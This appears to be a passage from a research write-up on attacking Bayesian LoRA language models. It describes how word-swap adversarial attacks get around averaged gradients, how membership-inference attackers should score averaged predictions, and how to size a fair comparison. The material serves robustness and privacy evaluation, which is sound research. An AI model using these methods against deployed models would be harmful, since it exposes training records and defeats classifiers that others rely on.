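An attacker can easily get around the cancelled gradient in two ways. One is to shortlist candidate swaps using each weight sample's gradient separately, since these gradients aren't zero. The other is to skip gradients and run the model on every candidate. For a 50-word text with 500 possible single swaps, testing them all with ten weight samples takes 5,000 runs of the model.

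The attacker then has to rank the candidates by the loss of the averaged prediction, as Feng and colleagues recommend for images. Averaging the samples' separate losses can pick the wrong swap. Here are two invented candidates and the probability of the right label under four weight samples:

| Swap | Four weight samples | Average of the four losses | Averaged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" → "decent" | 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
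| "good" → "passable" | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.01 | 1.23 | 0.68 |

"Passable" has the higher average loss because one sample is badly wrong, but the model's answer stays the same. "Decent" changes it.

Noise is a bigger practical problem. If the attacker draws new weight samples for each candidate, a swap can look good because of a lucky draw. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the right label's probability across weight samples, $M$ the number of samples per candidate, and $\rho$ the correlation between two candidates' probabilities across samples. The variance of the measured difference between the two is

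$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{M} \ \text{with fresh samples}, \qquad \frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{M} \ \text{with the same samples for both}$$

The correlation is likely to be high, because two versions of a text that differ in one word are nearly the same input. With $\sigma = 0.1$, $M = 10$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.045 with fresh samples and 0.014 with shared ones. If one swap truly lowers the probability by 0.02 more than the other, the attacker ranks them correctly 67% of the time with fresh samples and 92% with shared ones. With fresh samples, the attacker would need $M = 100$ to do as well.

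The gap widens with 500 candidates. Even if none of the swaps has any effect, the luckiest one will seem to lower the probability by about 0.10 when each is scored on fresh samples. When all of them share the same samples, its apparent drop relative to the others is only about 0.03. With fresh samples, a greedy search that keeps the best-scoring swap at each step would mostly select swaps by chance, and a researcher could mistake its failure for robustness. Even with shared samples, the attacker should confirm the final text on new ones, since a swap may work only on the ten that the search used.

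If a service draws new weights for every query and returns only the result, an outside attacker cannot use the same weight samples across queries. The attacker then has to repeat queries and needs about ten times as many in this example.

Coarse outputs can also hinder an attack's search for effective word swaps. *Accuracy of TextFooler black box adversarial attacks* (2024) tested ensembles of eight networks that reported only how many networks voted for each label, so the attack couldn't detect a swap that brought a network close to changing its vote. On film reviews, TextFooler reduced the most robust ensemble's accuracy from 80.7% to 67.9%, and that of an ensemble of conventional networks from 86.9% to 0.3%. The paper attributes the attack's failure to the uninformative vote counts, but they can't be the whole explanation, because another ensemble trained with the same unusual loss fell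 to 0.2%. An attack with access to finer scores would help to show how much of the 67.9% accuracy reflects real robustness.

### What the membership attacker should average

Against a Bayesian classifier, the attacker should score the averaged probability of the right label and build the reference models with the classifier's Bayesian method and number of draws.

The variance formula of Liu and colleagues, which treats the target as a single posterior draw, can be extended to show what is at stake. If the target averages $T$ draws, and the attacker has $K$ reference models with $M$ draws each, the variance of the difference between the target's score and the reference average is roughly

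$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{K}\right)\sigma^2_{\text{inter}} + \left(\frac{1}{T} + \frac{1}{KM}\right)\sigma^2_{\text{intra}}$$

Suppose the variance between models trained on different data, $\sigma^2_{\text{inter}}$, and the variance between draws from one posterior, $\sigma^2_{\text{intra}}$, are both 1, and the attacker has one reference model with ten draws. The variance of the attacker's score is then 3.1 for an ordinary target ($T = 1$) and 2.2 for a Bayesian one ($T = 10$), so its standard deviation falls by about 16%. If the average scores of members and non-members were 0.9 standard deviations apart for the ordinary model, and the absolute gap stayed the same for the Bayesian one, the share of members caught at a 1% false-positive rate would rise from 7.7% to 10.4%.

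The gap may shrink, because Bayesian training discourages extreme confidence on training records, which should pull members' scores closer to non-members'. In this example, the Bayesian model leaks more than the ordinary one unless its gap shrinks by at least 16%. Theory doesn't settle whether it will shrink that much, and the answer may depend on the method and the size of the training set.

With a Bayesian language model, an attacker can average the probabilities from different weight samples either for each token or for the whole text. Suppose two weight samples give a 100-token text total losses of 200 and 205 nats. Averaging the two probabilities of the whole text gives a loss of 200.7, so the second sample contributes almost nothing. Averaging at every token lets both samples contribute throughout. If a service averages before choosing each next token, an attack on it should also average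 at every token.

When only the adapter is random, the distribution over weights concerns the fine-tuning data alone. A document from pretraining left its trace in $W_0$, which is identical in every sample and in the ordinary model, so Bayesian LoRA should neither hide nor expose it much. For fine-tuning records, the attacker can use the public base model for comparison, as Ran and colleagues did with ordinary adapters:

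$$s(x) = \log \bar{p}(x) - \log p_{\text{base}}(x)$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the averaged prediction. The base term needs no averaging, and it corrects for a text's difficulty equally well in both models.

### A fair test

Bayesian LoRA makes it easy to separate the effects of training and prediction, which Galinkin's comparison mixed. Two training runs give four versions to attack:

| Version | Adapter | Prediction |
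|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary LoRA | One pass |
| Ordinary, rescaled | The same ordinary adapter | One pass with temperature scaling |
| Bayesian, mean weights | Bayesian LoRA | One pass with the average weights |
| Bayesian, averaged | The same Bayesian adapter | Average over ten draws |

The difference between the first and third rows is the effect of Bayesian training, and the difference between the last two rows is the effect of averaging. The second row shows how much of any change comes from calibration alone.

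All four versions need the same base model, LoRA rank and fine-tuning records. Members should be drawn at random from those records to avoid the mismatched test sets that inflated early results on language models. The two adapters should reach about the same accuracy on new records, because a model that has learned less will usually leak less. Lin and colleagues train with label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability onto the wrong labels. This lowers confidence by itself, so the ordinary adapter should be trained with it too.

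Attackers should see the same outputs from every version. If the Bayesian service also publishes an uncertainty score, that belongs in a separate test.

Adversarial attacks should search separately against each version, using the same lists of substitutes and the same number of candidates. Giving every version the same number of model runs would weaken the attack on the averaged version, which needs ten runs per candidate. The attacks should include inserted arguments as well as word swaps, because synonyms had little effect on Jev.

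Comparisons also need to control for randomness in the model. Hu and colleagues sent each original and altered question three times and counted an attack as successful only if at least two of the three answers to the altered question were wrong. Repeating unaltered questions produced errors 0.17% of the time, which serves as a baseline. They also discarded edits that changed the correct answer. Without that check, the success rate of one attack, which adds wrong options that closely resemble the right one, would have been 38.4% instead of 8.3%.

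### How many records and runs it needs

Suppose an attack catches 5% of one model's members and 4% of the other's at a 1% false-positive rate. To detect that difference 80% of the time with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of members per model has to be about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.04 \times 0.96)}{(0.05 - 0.04)^2} \approx 6{,}700$$

This assumes that the attacker knows the exact threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. In practice the attacker estimates it from a sample of non-members, and with 6,700 of them the estimate depends on the top 67 scores. If scores follow bell curves of equal width and each model has its own sample, this noise cuts the chance of detecting the difference from 80% to about 29%. The test would need about 26,500 members and as many non-members per model to restore the 80% chance. Non-members are usually easier to find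 than members, so the simplest remedy is to collect many more of them. Scoring the same records on both models also helps, because the attack will catch some of the same members on both.

The six training sets in the standard Bayesian LoRA tests are far too small for this. They contain between 640 and about 5,000 questions each, so a researcher would have to use a larger dataset or pool many training runs.

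Each method needs several runs, because two runs of the same method can differ by chance. If the share of members an attack identifies varies between runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point, detecting a one-point difference between methods takes about 16 runs of each. The three or four runs common in this literature could reliably detect only differences of about two points or more.

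Adversarial attacks need fewer records because the rates are higher. Telling 50% accuracy under attack from 55% takes about 1,560 texts per model.

The training needs little computing. Samplawski and colleagues report that a typical adapter trains in 5 to 20 minutes on one graphics processor, so 32 training runs would take less than 11 hours, though reference models for the membership attack would multiply that. The word-swap search needs more computing. At 5,000 model runs per text for each round of single swaps, 1,560 texts require 7.8 million model runs per round for one averaged model.
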